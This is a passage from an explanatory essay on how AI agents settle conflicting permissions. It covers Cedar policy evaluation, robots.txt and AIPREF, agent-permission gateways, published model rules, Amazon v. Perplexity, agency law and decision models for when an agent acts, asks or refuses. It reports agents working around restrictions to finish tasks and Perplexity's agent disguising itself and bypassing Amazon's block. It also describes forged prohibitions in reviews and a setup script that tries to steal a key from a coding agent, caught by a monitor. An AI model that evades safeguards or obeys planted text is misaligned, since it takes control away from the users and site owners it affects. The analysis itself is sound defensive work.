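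Ordinary testing can miss these errors too. One Cloud Please describes a permit that lets people log in from the main site, or from anywhere with a special emergency account. The permit's author has misspelt the field for the emergency account. Cedar doesn't evaluate the second half of an "or" when the first half is true, so logins from the main site work normally, and the rule fails only when someone needs the emergency account to log in from elsewhere.

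When Cedar evaluates a request, it returns a list of errors along with its decision, even when the decision is Allow. One Cloud Please suggests that developers could turn an Allow into a Deny whenever that list contains an error. This blocks the unconfirmed payment, but it also blocks requests where the only rule that failed was a permit that another permit made unnecessary. A developer could avoid that by overriding the Allow only when a forbid failed.

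### Cedar as a control on agents

Agent developers have begun to use Cedar to check agents' tool calls. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that checks each call against Cedar policies at a gateway between the agent and its tools. The policies stay outside the agent's code. AWS says that once an operator attaches them, the gateway blocks every call they don't permit.

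Operators can describe a policy in ordinary language, which the service converts into Cedar. Software therefore interprets the operator's wording once, when a person can still inspect the result, rather than at every purchase. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, each policy must also pass validation against a schema that the service generates from the list of tools. Cedar otherwise leaves this check to developers.

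AWS warns that if the gateway lacks the rights it needs to evaluate policies, it denies all tool calls, even those the operator has written permits for. AWS also describes a testing mode that logs each decision without enforcing it. If an operator forgets to switch modes after testing, the gateway will keep logging denials, but the agent can still make the denied calls.

Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, handles errors differently from Cedar. According to its documentation, an evaluation error always blocks the tool call, and developers can't change this. If an operator moved the ink rules from plain Cedar to Strands without changing them, Strands would block the unconfirmed payment. Developers can choose how to handle errors in their own supporting code, such as the part that identifies the user. By default the program stops with an error message, but they can have it deny the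 call or let it proceed.

Strands also lets an operator load new policies while the agent is running. If the new file is invalid, the old policies stay in force and the operator gets an error message. This is sensible for a routine update, but if an operator rushes to add a ban and makes a typo, the agent keeps working under the old rules until someone reads the message.

An agent can continue its task after being denied permission. *A Policy-Aware Agent Loop with Cedar and OpenClaw* (2026) demonstrates a version of the OpenClaw agent in which Cedar checks every tool call and the agent uses each denial to plan its next step.

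### How the web formats settle conflicts

In robots.txt, the most specific rule wins, meaning the one with the longest matching path, so "Allow: /ink/" makes an exception to "Disallow: /". Under deny-overrides, the general ban would override that exception, so a Cedar author has to write the exception into the ban itself, as the ink operator did with "unless".

If an "Allow" and a "Disallow" line have equally long paths, the standard by Koster and colleagues recommends, but does not require, that the crawler follow the "Allow" line. Python's parser has traditionally ignored length and used the first line that matches, much like XACML's first-applicable algorithm. If "Disallow: /" came first in the file, Python's parser would keep a crawler out of the ink pages, while a parser that followed the standard would let it in.

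Specificity also determines which group of lines a crawler follows: if one group names the crawler, it ignores the group addressed to all crawlers. Suppose the ink shop bars all crawlers from the checkout, then adds a separate group that bars one named crawler from its customer reviews. The named crawler may now enter the checkout, because its own group doesn't mention the checkout. By adding one prohibition, the owner has accidentally removed another, which can't happen under a rule that prohibitions always override permissions.

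Crawlers may visit any address that matches no line in robots.txt, which in XACML's terms means treating NotApplicable as Permit. OASIS advises against this in open environments, where people can write the same address in several ways. For example, a server may treat "/ink/../checkout" as the checkout page, but a program that compares only the text would find no match with "Disallow: /checkout" and would therefore treat the page as open.

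AIPREF applies the most restrictive statement, so a use is disallowed if any statement disallows it. Otherwise, the use is allowed if at least one statement allows it, and unknown if none does. A newcomer asked on the IETF mailing list about a header and a robots.txt file with opposite preferences. Under this rule, the refusal applies whether the publisher put it in the header or the file.

The difference from robots.txt makes sense given who writes the rules. A robots.txt file usually has one author, whose narrow exceptions should be followed. AIPREF statements can come from different places and possibly different people, and a longer path doesn't indicate whose preference should prevail.

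AIPREF uses one result, "unknown", for the cases that XACML separates into NotApplicable and Indeterminate. An unreadable refusal therefore can't override a permission, much as in Cedar. The table shows each system's decision when a permission is present and when no rule applies.

| System | Permission and working prohibition | Permission and unreadable or failed prohibition | No applicable rule |
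|---|---|---|---|
| XACML, deny-overrides | Deny | Indeterminate, so the enforcer's bias decides | NotApplicable, so the enforcer's bias decides |
| Cedar | Deny | Allow | Deny |
| Strands Agents | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Robots.txt | The longer path wins, and "Allow" should win a tie | Allow, unless the parser repairs the prohibition | Allow |
| AIPREF | Disallowed | Allowed | Unknown, so each developer decides |

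When rules conflict, Cedar and AIPREF both apply the most restrictive one, but only if the system can evaluate it. Operators who rely on this for protection need to know what the system does with a prohibition it can't evaluate.

### The veto objection

If the most restrictive rule always wins, anyone who can add a rule can block any action that the rule is allowed to cover. Adding a permission won't restore the action, so anyone who wants it back has to find the prohibition and persuade someone with the right access to change it. Suppose a hosting company configures every site on its servers to send an AIPREF header that refuses AI training. A publisher who wants developers to train on her essays can write "train-ai=y" in robots.txt, but the header overrides her permission.

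Honest mistakes also add up. If ten parties each added rules that blocked 2% of legitimate requests, independently of one another, about 18% of those requests would fail. Each party would see only the 2% that its own rules blocked.

On the other hand, a veto lets a person stop an agent without understanding the rest of its rules. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes an emergency shutdown made of one unconditional forbid, which disables every tool behind the gateway, whatever permits exist. Under permit-overrides, a single forgotten permit would keep part of the system running. Worse, anyone who can add a rule can grant access to anything that rule covers. For payments and deletions, a wrongly blocked action is usually easier to correct than a wrongly permitted one.

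Stopping can still cause harm. An agent that has paid for the ink but can no longer open the order page can't correct a wrong delivery address. An attacker who could add one forbid rule could use the emergency shutdown to disable every agent in the company.

Some systems weaken the veto by ranking rules. NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated* describes a service that uses Cedar's conditions but lets administrators set the priority that determines whether a forbid rule prevails. This allows a trusted party to override a mistaken ban. It also makes the result depend on how rules are ordered, which Cedar's designers wanted to avoid, and an emergency stop works only if it ranks above every other rule.

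Li and colleagues describe other ways to combine rules. Under a majority rule, the decision supported by more rules wins. This removes the veto but gives an advantage to anyone who can add several copies of a rule. Under weak consensus, the system permits a request only if at least one rule permits it and none denies it, and it reports a conflict if rules disagree. A single objector can still hold up the action, but a person can see the disagreement and settle it. Strong consensus requires every rule to permit the request, so even a rule that doesn't apply prevents approval. An agent that needed strong consensus could do very little on a web where most sites have published nothing about agents.

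A more direct remedy is to limit what each party's rules can cover. Cedar's guide tells developers to be careful about who can modify policies, and in AWS's photo service Jane's rules cover only her albums. A shop's prohibitions could bind an agent only on that shop's site, while a user's could cover the user's own money and accounts. A hostile shop could then block only purchases from itself, which it could refuse anyway. This doesn't resolve every conflict, since a user and a shop both have a legitimate say over the same order.

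## When users, operators and site owners disagree

A user and a shop may both have a legitimate say over an order, but many other people can write text that an agent reads. While buying ink, the agent may read a customer review, a rival shop's advertisement and a message from another company's agent, any of which could contain a sentence permitting or forbidding the purchase. The agent, or whoever builds it, has to decide whose rules count before applying a combining rule such as deny-overrides, because a combining rule counts every rule it receives.

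### Authenticity and authority

That decision involves two tests. A signal is authentic if it really comes from the person or organisation it names. The issuer has authority if they are entitled to decide whether the action is allowed. A signal can pass either test and fail the other.

| Signal | Is it authentic? | Would the named issuer have authority? |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves the payment in the agent's own confirmation window | Yes | Yes, because the card is the user's |
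| The shop's manifest tells agents to pay without asking the user | Yes | No, because the shop has no say over the user's card |
| A fraudster's email, in the operator's name, raises the spending limit | No | Yes, because the operator set the limit |
| A review posted in the printer maker's name tells agents to order a second printer | No | No |

Software can verify a message's authenticity more easily than its sender's authority. If the agent fetches the manifest over an encrypted connection, it has good evidence that the file came from the shop's server. But authority depends on facts that people often don't write down. The user in the small office may be an employee whose manager has to approve large orders, and the agent can confirm that the request came from the employee's account without knowing about that requirement.

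Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a program that acted on a genuine request without checking whether the user was allowed to do what they asked. A company let its customers run a compiler, a program that translates code, and choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory, which contained the billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the output file, the compiler overwrote it. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it used its own permission to carry out the request.

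An AI agent usually holds the user's payment card and the operator's tools while it reads text from strangers. If it checks only whether it is able to carry out a request, it will often find that it can, whether or not the person asking is entitled to use the card or the tools.

### Anthropic's rules for Claude

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave and that it uses in training them. Claude takes instructions from three kinds of "principals": Anthropic, operators and users. Anthropic sets the outer limits, operators can adjust Claude's behaviour within them, and users can adjust it further within what the operator allows. Whether someone is an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, so an Anthropic employee who builds an app on Claude counts as an operator.

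Everyone else, including the ink shop, is a non-principal. Claude should treat instructions in a web page, an email or a search result as information, not orders. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take that into account when deciding what to do, but base the decision on what its principals want.

When an operator's instructions conflict or are ambiguous, Claude should look for the best overall interpretation. If one instruction is more permissive and the other more cautious, it should err towards the cautious one. For example, if the ink operator's settings include both "complete purchases without interrupting the user" and "confirm every payment", Claude should confirm each payment. It should generally raise the conflict with the user only if it has good evidence that the operator meant the user to see the instructions, or if another important norm requires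 it.

Some apparent conflicts between an operator and a user come from situations the operator didn't foresee. Anthropic gives the example of an operator who asks for formal English and a user who writes in French. The operator may have wanted formality and not thought about other languages, or may have wanted English specifically. If nothing else in the instructions helps, Claude might answer formally in both languages. This is a lenient reading of the operator's words, and it works because adding a second version is almost no trouble. An agent deciding whether to make a payment can't satisfy both readings this way.

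Under the constitution, Claude should also examine a request to unlock behaviour more closely than a request to be more careful, whether it comes from an operator or a user. An operator can give users more trust than they would normally have, up to the operator's own level. An operator can also restrict what Claude does for users, but can't turn Claude against their basic interests. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look for help elsewhere.

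If an agent that lacks the authority to approve an action relays an approval, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved it. The constitution states, "Approval authority cannot expand via delegation down a chain of command." Claude should also check consequential approvals against other available information, especially when an action is harmful or irrevocable, and be sceptical of appeals to urgency or special authority.

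Suppose the office uses one agent for budgeting and another for shopping. The budgeting agent writes, "The manager has approved $900 for toner." Even if the message is authentic, the budgeting agent can't approve spending. The shopping agent therefore has a claim to check, perhaps in the office's approval records, rather than permission to spend. Checking also protects against honest errors, such as the budgeting agent misreading "$90" as "$900."

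The rule on approvals in Claude's constitution covers one of the most likely ways for an agent to gain authority it was not given. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, therefore overstates the problem when it says the document "doesn't really consider inter-agent and inter-model communication". But the rule leaves the receiving agent to work out what authority the sender has, and in a long chain of agents from several companies, the receiving agent may have no way to find out.

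### OpenAI's and Microsoft's rules

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, uses a similar order, which it calls the chain of command. The company revised the document in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. These developers are the businesses that build on OpenAI's models, so they correspond to Anthropic's operators.

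OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why the company wants models to follow such an order of priority instead of their own idea of the good. It describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, not one for models to pursue autonomously. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". On this argument, a user's instruction carries weight because of who gave it, even where the model might have chosen better.

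When instructions are unclear, OpenAI's revised Model Spec relies on intent. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to understand what people intend and value, so that they can judge well where their instructions don't cover a case and still respect people's wishes and oversight. Instructions are usually the clearest signal of what people want, but not the only one. Newsroom America reports that a new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences.

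The ink agent can learn a good deal about its user from context of this kind. If she has bought the same black cartridge every two months for a year, "the usual ink" is hardly ambiguous. The agent can learn much less about what it is authorized to do, because her purchase history doesn't show that the shop accepts orders from agents or that her manager would approve a bulk purchase.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version from a year earlier, has more exact rules for conflicts. Higher-level instructions override lower-level ones, and later instructions replace earlier ones at the same level. Quoted text, attachments and tool outputs have no authority by default, but someone with authority can delegate some to them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice.

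The 2025 rules could resolve the ink operator's two contradictory lines differently from Anthropic's. If both lines are in a single message, neither counts as later, and the model has to judge what the operator meant. But if the operator first wrote "confirm every payment" and afterwards sent "complete purchases without interrupting the user", the second would replace the first, and the agent would stop confirming. People normally change their minds this way, by giving a new instruction. Anthropic's preference for the cautious line is safer if the operator forgot the first instruction, but more irritating if the operator meant to withdraw it.

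Site owners can gain authority over an agent through delegation. A shop's manifest reaches the agent as tool output, so under the 2025 rules it has no authority of its own. If the operator's instructions include "obey the manifest of any site you visit", the manifest gains authority, but only as much as the operator had and chose to pass on. A careful operator will limit that authority to the site's own pages.

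Mowshowitz also argues that many of the revision's new examples teach little about difficult cases, because several considerations already settle their answers. This matters for permissions, where the difficult cases arise when a sensible reading of the user's intent conflicts with a doubtful instruction from someone else.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the code's overriding objective is that humans must retain meaningful control over AI. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) describes a ranking in which human control comes before capability, autonomy and finishing the task. A model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft wasn't yet training models on the draft. It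 planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year, after a public consultation, and use it from 2027.

Anthropic's constitution contains a gentler version of the same duty. When Claude meets an obstacle in a long task, such as a denied permission, it should be wary of reasoning that the safeguard doesn't apply. Reporting that it can't see a way to do the task as specified is much better than subverting the safeguard. Agents have repeatedly worked around restrictions to finish their work, and both companies are responding to that tendency.

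A duty to fail determines what an agent does once it knows that a rule binds it, but not whether the rule binds it. If the ink shop's checkout displays "no automated orders", an agent under this duty must stop if the shop's rule binds it, and otherwise has no reason to. The chains of command that Anthropic and OpenAI have published include the developer, the operator and the user, but not the site owner. The shop's wishes therefore matter only indirectly, if the law protects them, if ignoring them would harm someone, or if a principal would want the agent to respect them.

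### Amazon v. Perplexity

A lawsuit in California has tested whether a user's permission is enough when the site owner objects. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon says it told Perplexity in November 2024 to stop sending agents to buy on its site, and that Perplexity agreed. The next year, Comet's agent began shopping there. According to Amazon, the agent identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, and when Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025, Perplexity took less than a day to release an update that got past it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Liability under both laws depends on whether someone had authorisation to use a computer.

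Amazon argued that companies offering to buy things for customers should do so openly and respect a business's decision whether to take part. It compared them with food delivery apps, which work with the restaurants whose meals they sell. It also complained of security risks to customers' accounts and a worse shopping experience.

Perplexity answered that the agent is the user's assistant and has the same permissions as the user. The customer has an Amazon account, has asked the agent to use it, and keeps the login details on their own device. On this view, a shop has no more right to turn away a customer's software than an assistant the customer has hired, and the agent needn't identify itself as separate from the user. Perplexity also accused Amazon of wanting people to see its advertisements, which an agent ignores.

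The disagreement is about who visits Amazon's site when a customer uses Comet. If Comet is her tool, like a screen reader, she is the only visitor, and Amazon has already let her in. But if Perplexity is visiting on her behalf, it is a second visitor, which Amazon has told to stay out.

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. It barred Comet's agent from customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. She found that Amazon would probably win, citing strong evidence that Perplexity had entered those accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Later that month the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, temporarily put the injunction on hold, and it was still on hold at the end of March.

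The ruling followed the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a website that combined people's accounts from several social networks. Facebook users gave it permission to use their accounts, but Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP address. Power Ventures switched IP addresses and continued. The court held that the users' permission was no longer enough after the letter. It gave the example of someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. The friend has agreed to let him open the box, but he still needs the bank's permission to be in the building.

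An agent needs permission from both the user and the site owner, because each controls something different. Similarly, someone collecting jewellery that a friend keeps in a bank needs the friend's permission to take it and the bank's permission to enter. If Amazon allowed agents on its site, an agent would still need a customer's consent to spend the customer's money, and that consent alone may not entitle it to use Amazon's servers.

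Perplexity's position is stronger than the bank comparison makes it seem. People need software to use the web, and a rule that let sites choose their visitors' software could exclude a blind customer who shops through an agent. Large shops also build their own shopping agents, so they have a commercial reason to block other companies' agents. Whether site owners should be allowed to block them for that reason is a question of competition and disability law, and hacking statutes are a poor way to settle it.

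These cases also leave room for many ordinary errands. In both, the site owner had told the company directly to stop and had put up a technical block. In *Power Ventures* the court declined to treat a breach of a website's terms of use as enough on its own. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the same court thought that collecting data from public pages probably didn't count as access without authorisation, since those pages require none. An agent that compares ink prices on public pages is therefore in a much stronger legal position than one that logs in after a warning. A misspelt line in robots.txt, which the company behind the agent may never have noticed, is a much weaker signal than a letter and a technical block.

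### How human agents handle unclear instructions

Perplexity's picture of a hired assistant comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, such as brokers and estate agents. Courts have long dealt with unclear instructions to such people.

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US law by the American Law Institute, an agent has authority to take an action if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants them to. Whether the belief is reasonable depends on how a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand the instructions, given the circumstances and the principal's aims. The authority also covers steps that are needed for the task, even if nobody mentioned them.

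The earlier *Restatement (Second)* (1958) has a more specific rule for ambiguity. If instructions are ambiguous because of facts the agent doesn't know, the agent may act on a reasonable reading, even if it turns out to be wrong. If the agent should have realised the instructions were ambiguous, they have authority only for what the principal really meant, except in an emergency. An agent who notices the ambiguity and guesses therefore risks acting without authority, which is a strong reason to ask.

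English courts reached a similar position over about a century. In *Ireland v Livingston* (1872), a merchant in Liverpool ordered 500 tons of sugar from agents in Mauritius, weeks away by letter, and added that 50 tons more or less didn't matter. The agents could find only about 400 tons at his price and shipped that. The merchant refused it, but the House of Lords held that the agents had read an unclear order reasonably and in good faith. In *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), however, the Court of Appeal thought that someone who can see that their instructions are ambiguous may have to ask for clarification before acting, since modern communications make that easy.

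How the rule applies to the ink depends on what the agent knows. Suppose the office has two printers that take different cartridges. An agent that has seen only one of them in the order history can reasonably buy for that one, but if it has seen both, it should ask which the user means unless it can tell some other way. The rule also separates reading from acting, much as this subject requires. The agent should work hard to understand the instruction, and if it notices that it has failed, that changes what it may do next.

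Agency law is also consistent with Anthropic's treatment of relayed approvals. An outsider may sometimes rely on an agent's apparent authority, but only if the principal did something to create that appearance. An agent can't expand their own authority by saying that the principal has agreed.

The comparison fits badly in other respects. According to a comment in the third *Restatement*, computer programs are instruments of the people who use them and can't be agents in the legal sense. This undermines the main incentive in the rule about ambiguity, which is that a broker may have to pay for a wrong guess. When a program guesses wrongly, the user, the operator or the shop bears the loss. Developers therefore have to build in the caution that liability encourages in people.

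Human agents don't usually serve two principals at once. An estate agent who acts for both buyer and seller generally has to tell them and get their consent, because their interests conflict. An AI agent routinely serves both an operator and a user. The operator usually ranks higher, and the user may never see the operator's instructions, so a user who thinks of the agent as her own assistant is at least partly mistaken.

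The law of agency is least useful for disputes with the site owner. It mostly settles whether an agent's acts bind the principal, for example whether the user has to pay for the ink. A principal can't give an agent rights over other people's property that the principal doesn't have. So the hired-assistant comparison supports a customer's freedom to send someone else to the shop, but doesn't establish that the shop has to let them in.

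### How much proof a restriction needs

Anthropic scrutinises requests that unlock behaviour more closely than requests that restrict it, which suggests a general principle that a restriction needs less proof of authority than a grant of permission. This principle resembles the asymmetric rule for malformed signals, but it applies to doubts about who wrote a signal rather than what it means.

An agent can follow some restrictions without knowing who wrote them. Suppose a user's message includes a paragraph, attributed to the operator, that tells the agent not to buy anything today. The agent can't verify who wrote it, but the user could have called off the purchase anyway, so the instruction is valid either way. If the paragraph instead raised the operator's spending limit, its origin would matter, because the user can't raise that limit.

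In less obvious cases, an agent can compare the expected costs of obeying and ignoring a prohibition. Let *p* be the chance that the prohibition is genuine, *H* the cost of ignoring a genuine one and *D* the cost of obeying a false one. Obeying is better when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*, or equivalently when *p* > *D*/(*H* + *D*). If an unauthorised order would cost $95 and a needless delay $5, the agent should obey any prohibition with more than a 5% chance of being genuine. With the same costs, it should act on a grant of permission only if it is more than 95% sure the grant is genuine.

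The asymmetry depends on how much harm each mistake would do, however, and it can be reversed, as with the ink subscription that a doubtful prohibition kept an agent from cancelling. If the subscription renews tonight for $95 and ignoring a genuine prohibition would cause only $5 worth of inconvenience, the agent should obey only if it is more than 95% sure that the prohibition is genuine. An agent should obey a doubtful restriction when stopping would do little harm, which is often but not always the case.

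The calculation also treats *p* as fixed, but an attacker can change it. If agents are known to obey any prohibition that has a 5% chance of being real, a rival of the ink shop can post reviews saying that the operator has banned automated orders. This is a worse version of the veto objection, because the rival has no standing at all. Accepting prohibitions this easily would also end up weakening the restrictions it was meant to protect. Once false prohibitions are common enough, perhaps only one in fifty is genuine, and an agent using the same calculation would ignore them all.

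Anthropic's rule avoids part of this problem because it applies to operators and users, who have some authority over the agent. A prohibition in a review counts only as information. The same idea works more generally if the agent assumes each text came from the least trusted person who could have written it, and follows a prohibition only if that person has the authority to stop the action.

| Where the prohibition appears | Least trusted likely author | What it can stop without further proof |
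|---|---|---|
| The user's own message, in the operator's name | The user | Anything the user could call off |
| The manifest on the shop's server | The shop | Actions on the shop's site |
| A customer review | Anyone | Nothing, though the agent may mention it to the user |
| A message from another agent, reporting a halt by the operator | That agent, or someone who deceived it | Nothing permanently, but a short pause to check may be sensible |

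The agent still needs less proof that a message is authentic when it restricts an action than when it permits one. This doesn't let anyone restrict actions they have no authority over. A shop gains little by forging a restriction from the operator, because it could have refused the order openly.

The last row is the hardest. A reported halt may be the first sign of a real emergency, such as a stolen card, and waiting for proof could be expensive. But if the agent pauses every time, anyone who can deceive one agent can stall another. It helps to keep the pause narrow and check the report through a channel the sender doesn't control. For instance, the agent could hold back the payment while it asks the operator's server directly. Permission to resume is a grant, so if the agent demands strong proof before accepting one, a forged halt that took a moment to send could take a person hours to lift.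 Letting the pause expire automatically would avoid that delay, but the agent would then resume spending even if the operator really had tried to stop it and couldn't get a second message through.

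## Choosing between acting, refusing and asking

An agent that receives a doubtful halt signal, or a permission it can't interpret, can usually ask someone entitled to decide instead of obeying or carrying on. The calculation in the previous section left this option out. Including it changes the result considerably, because even a fairly confident agent may do better to ask first.

### A model with four numbers

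Suppose an agent has interpreted a signal as well as it can and still isn't sure what it may do. Let *p* now be the chance that the entitled person would permit the action. *B* is the benefit of acting if they would, *H* is the harm of acting if they wouldn't, and *c* is the cost of asking, including delay and interruption. Assume for the moment that the person always answers correctly and that the agent accepts the answer. The options then have these expected values:

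- Acting: *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*
- Refusing: 0
- Asking: *pB* − *c*, since the agent acts only after a yes but pays for the question either way

If there is nobody to ask, the agent should act when *p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*) and otherwise refuse. Asking beats refusing when *p* > *c*/*B* and beats acting when *p* < 1 − *c*/*H*, so the agent should ask when *p* is between those two values. If *c* is greater than *BH*/(*B* + *H*), no value of *p* meets both conditions and the agent should never ask.

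If the ink purchase has *B* = 10, *H* = 90 and *c* = 1, in arbitrary units, the agent should refuse when *p* is below 0.1, ask when it is between 0.1 and about 0.989, and act when it is higher. If reading a public product page has the same *B* and *c* but an *H* of only 1, the agent should refuse when *p* is below about 0.09 and act when it is higher. It should never ask, because asking would be as bad as the mistake it could prevent.

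| *p* | Purchase: act | Purchase: ask | Best choice | Page: act | Page: ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −85 | −0.5 | Refuse | −0.45 | −0.5 | Refuse |
| 0.5 | −40 | 4 | Ask | 4.5 | 4 | Act |
| 0.95 | 5 | 8.5 | Ask | 9.45 | 8.5 | Act |
| 0.995 | 9.5 | 8.95 | Act | 9.945 | 8.95 | Act |

At *p* = 0.95, buying without asking is better than not buying, but asking first is better still. When the agent can ask, the confidence it needs to act alone rises from 0.9 to 0.989. This upper limit does not depend on the benefit *B*, because an agent that asks still gets the benefit whenever the person would have agreed. The usefulness of a purchase is therefore no reason to skip the question, unless waiting for the answer would reduce the benefit.

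Software designers have used this kind of model for decades. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing if the estimate was below one threshold, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if it was above a higher one, and asked the user if it was between the two. Users could set both thresholds.

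LookOut could also do less when it was unsure. If it couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it displayed the relevant week and let the user choose. Horvitz recommended this approach generally, because a smaller action done correctly spares the user from undoing a bad guess. This supports the earlier option of filling the basket but leaving the payment to the user.

### What a question costs and how good the answer is

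The cost *c* is rarely fixed. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time. Each question may delay the others, so an agent can't decide whether to ask based only on its own uncertainty. The paper proves that no ranking of questions calculated separately for each agent is always optimal. Its method, which estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other, cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average in simulations, compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

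An agent in their model can also look for the answer itself, such as in past records, and withdraw its question if it succeeds. Each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the office's files contain the manager's rule on bulk orders, and each search has a 50% chance of finding the rule if it is there. The first search then has a 25% chance of success, the second about 17% if the first fails, and the third 10% if both fail. An agent with other work may also benefit from asking earlier, since it can do that work while it waits.

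These results assume that the person answers correctly, but a hurried reviewer may approve requests they should have refused. If the reviewer wrongly approves a fraction *r* of forbidden requests, asking is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*rH* − *c*.

With *p* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.5, asking about the purchase is worth 5 − 22.5 − 1 = −18.5. Acting without asking is worth −40, so the agent should refuse. At this value of *p*, asking beats refusing only if the reviewer catches more than about 91% of forbidden purchases.

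Reviewer mistakes also narrow the range in which asking is the best choice. With a perfect reviewer, asking is best when the probability that the purchase is permitted is between 0.1 and 0.989. If the reviewer misses one forbidden purchase in ten, the range starts at about 0.53, and if they miss half, it runs only from about 0.84 to 0.98. If they miss more than roughly 89%, asking is never best. Asking a reviewer who approves everything adds only cost, which fits a general result in *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) that a question has no information value if the answer can't change what the agent believes, is authorised to do or expects to gain.

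*CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on personalised agents, contains a similar rule for unreliable answers. An agent should ask when its own chance of error is greater than the chance that the answer is wrong plus the burden of asking, measured as a fraction of the harm from a mistake. If the agent would be wrong 20% of the time and a question is 5% as bad as a mistake, it should ask only if the person is wrong less than 15% of the time. The rule treats a wrong yes and a wrong no as equally bad, so an agent following it would rely too much on the reviewer of a purchase, where a wrong yes does nine times as much harm as a wrong no.

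### Harms the model doesn't capture

It is hard to tell from *H* alone whether a harm can be repaired, and two mistakes with the same *H* can have quite different effects on human control. If the shop accepts returns and a wrong order costs 5 to undo, *H* falls from 90 to 5, and the agent can act without asking above *p* = 0.8. A file deleted without a backup can't be restored, so its owner loses control over it, whereas a user who receives the wrong ink can still decide what to do with it.

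Corrections are especially useful when they are easy to make. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that compares the value of asking first with the value of acting and being corrected afterwards. In a question-answering task where simulated users could correct a wrong answer, the assistant often calculated that asking first had no benefit. Acting without asking is sensible for a chat reply, but an agent that pays a fraudster can't rely on correcting the mistake later.

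Sometimes the agent can keep working and postpone only the irreversible step. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a security monitor that runs outside the agent and releases, refuses or defers each change the agent attempts. A language model or a person makes the final decision on deferred changes. If the monitor defers a file change, the agent continues on a private copy. The monitor can also hold back some network requests and give the agent a stand-in reply, but if the agent needs the real reply, the decision has to come before the request goes out.

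Their main example is a setup guide that tells a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves its work to the project's history. Such scripts are often legitimate, so the monitor defers the change. When the script runs on the private copy, it tries to send out the user's secret key. The monitor's policy blocks the transfer, and the reviewing model discards the script. In the decision model, waiting brings *p* close to zero without anyone having to ask the user. But a shop can't provide a private copy of a completed sale, so a payment needs a decision before it happens.

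Many agents can also make the same mistake at once. Suppose 10,000 copies of an agent read the same unclear line in a shop's manifest and each estimates *p* = 0.99. Acting is worth 9.0 to each copy and asking 8.9, so every copy acts. If the line means the same thing for all of them, there is a 1% chance that all 10,000 orders are unauthorised. A single answer from the shop's owner could have settled the matter for every copy, and asking is worth only 0.1 less to each copy than acting. A developer who runs many agents should therefore compare the burden of one question with the harm all the copies could do together.

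The model also depends on the agent's estimate of *p*, and an agent trained to finish tasks may estimate too high. Suppose the true value is 0.8 but the agent believes it is 0.995. It buys the ink without asking, which is worth −10 on average, compared with 7 for asking. If it instead believes 0.8 when the true value is 0.995, it asks unnecessarily and loses only 0.55. An agent that considers many ways of finishing a task and picks the one that looks most permissible will also tend to pick one whose *p* it has overestimated.

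Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer clarifying questions as their reasoning effort increased. The researchers also built an assistant that calculates the value of each question. In a household planning test, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences while asking about a fifth as many questions as a model trained specifically to ask them, which satisfied 44%.

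Finally, wrong permissions are harder to notice than wrong refusals, as Saltzer and Schroeder argued, so developers who rely on complaints will overestimate how often an agent has permission. If an agent makes 1,000 purchases, 100 of them without permission, and users notice only ten of those 100, the developer would estimate *p* at 0.99. That is just high enough for acting to be better than asking, so the developer would stop the agent from asking. But at the true value of 0.9, acting is worth nothing on average and asking is worth 8. The developer could avoid this error by checking a random sample of purchases with the people entitled to approve them.

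### The off-switch game

So far, the agent has asked whenever asking was best and accepted the answer. An agent that could bypass its overseer might have no reason to do either. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues studied when a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility would let that person turn it off.

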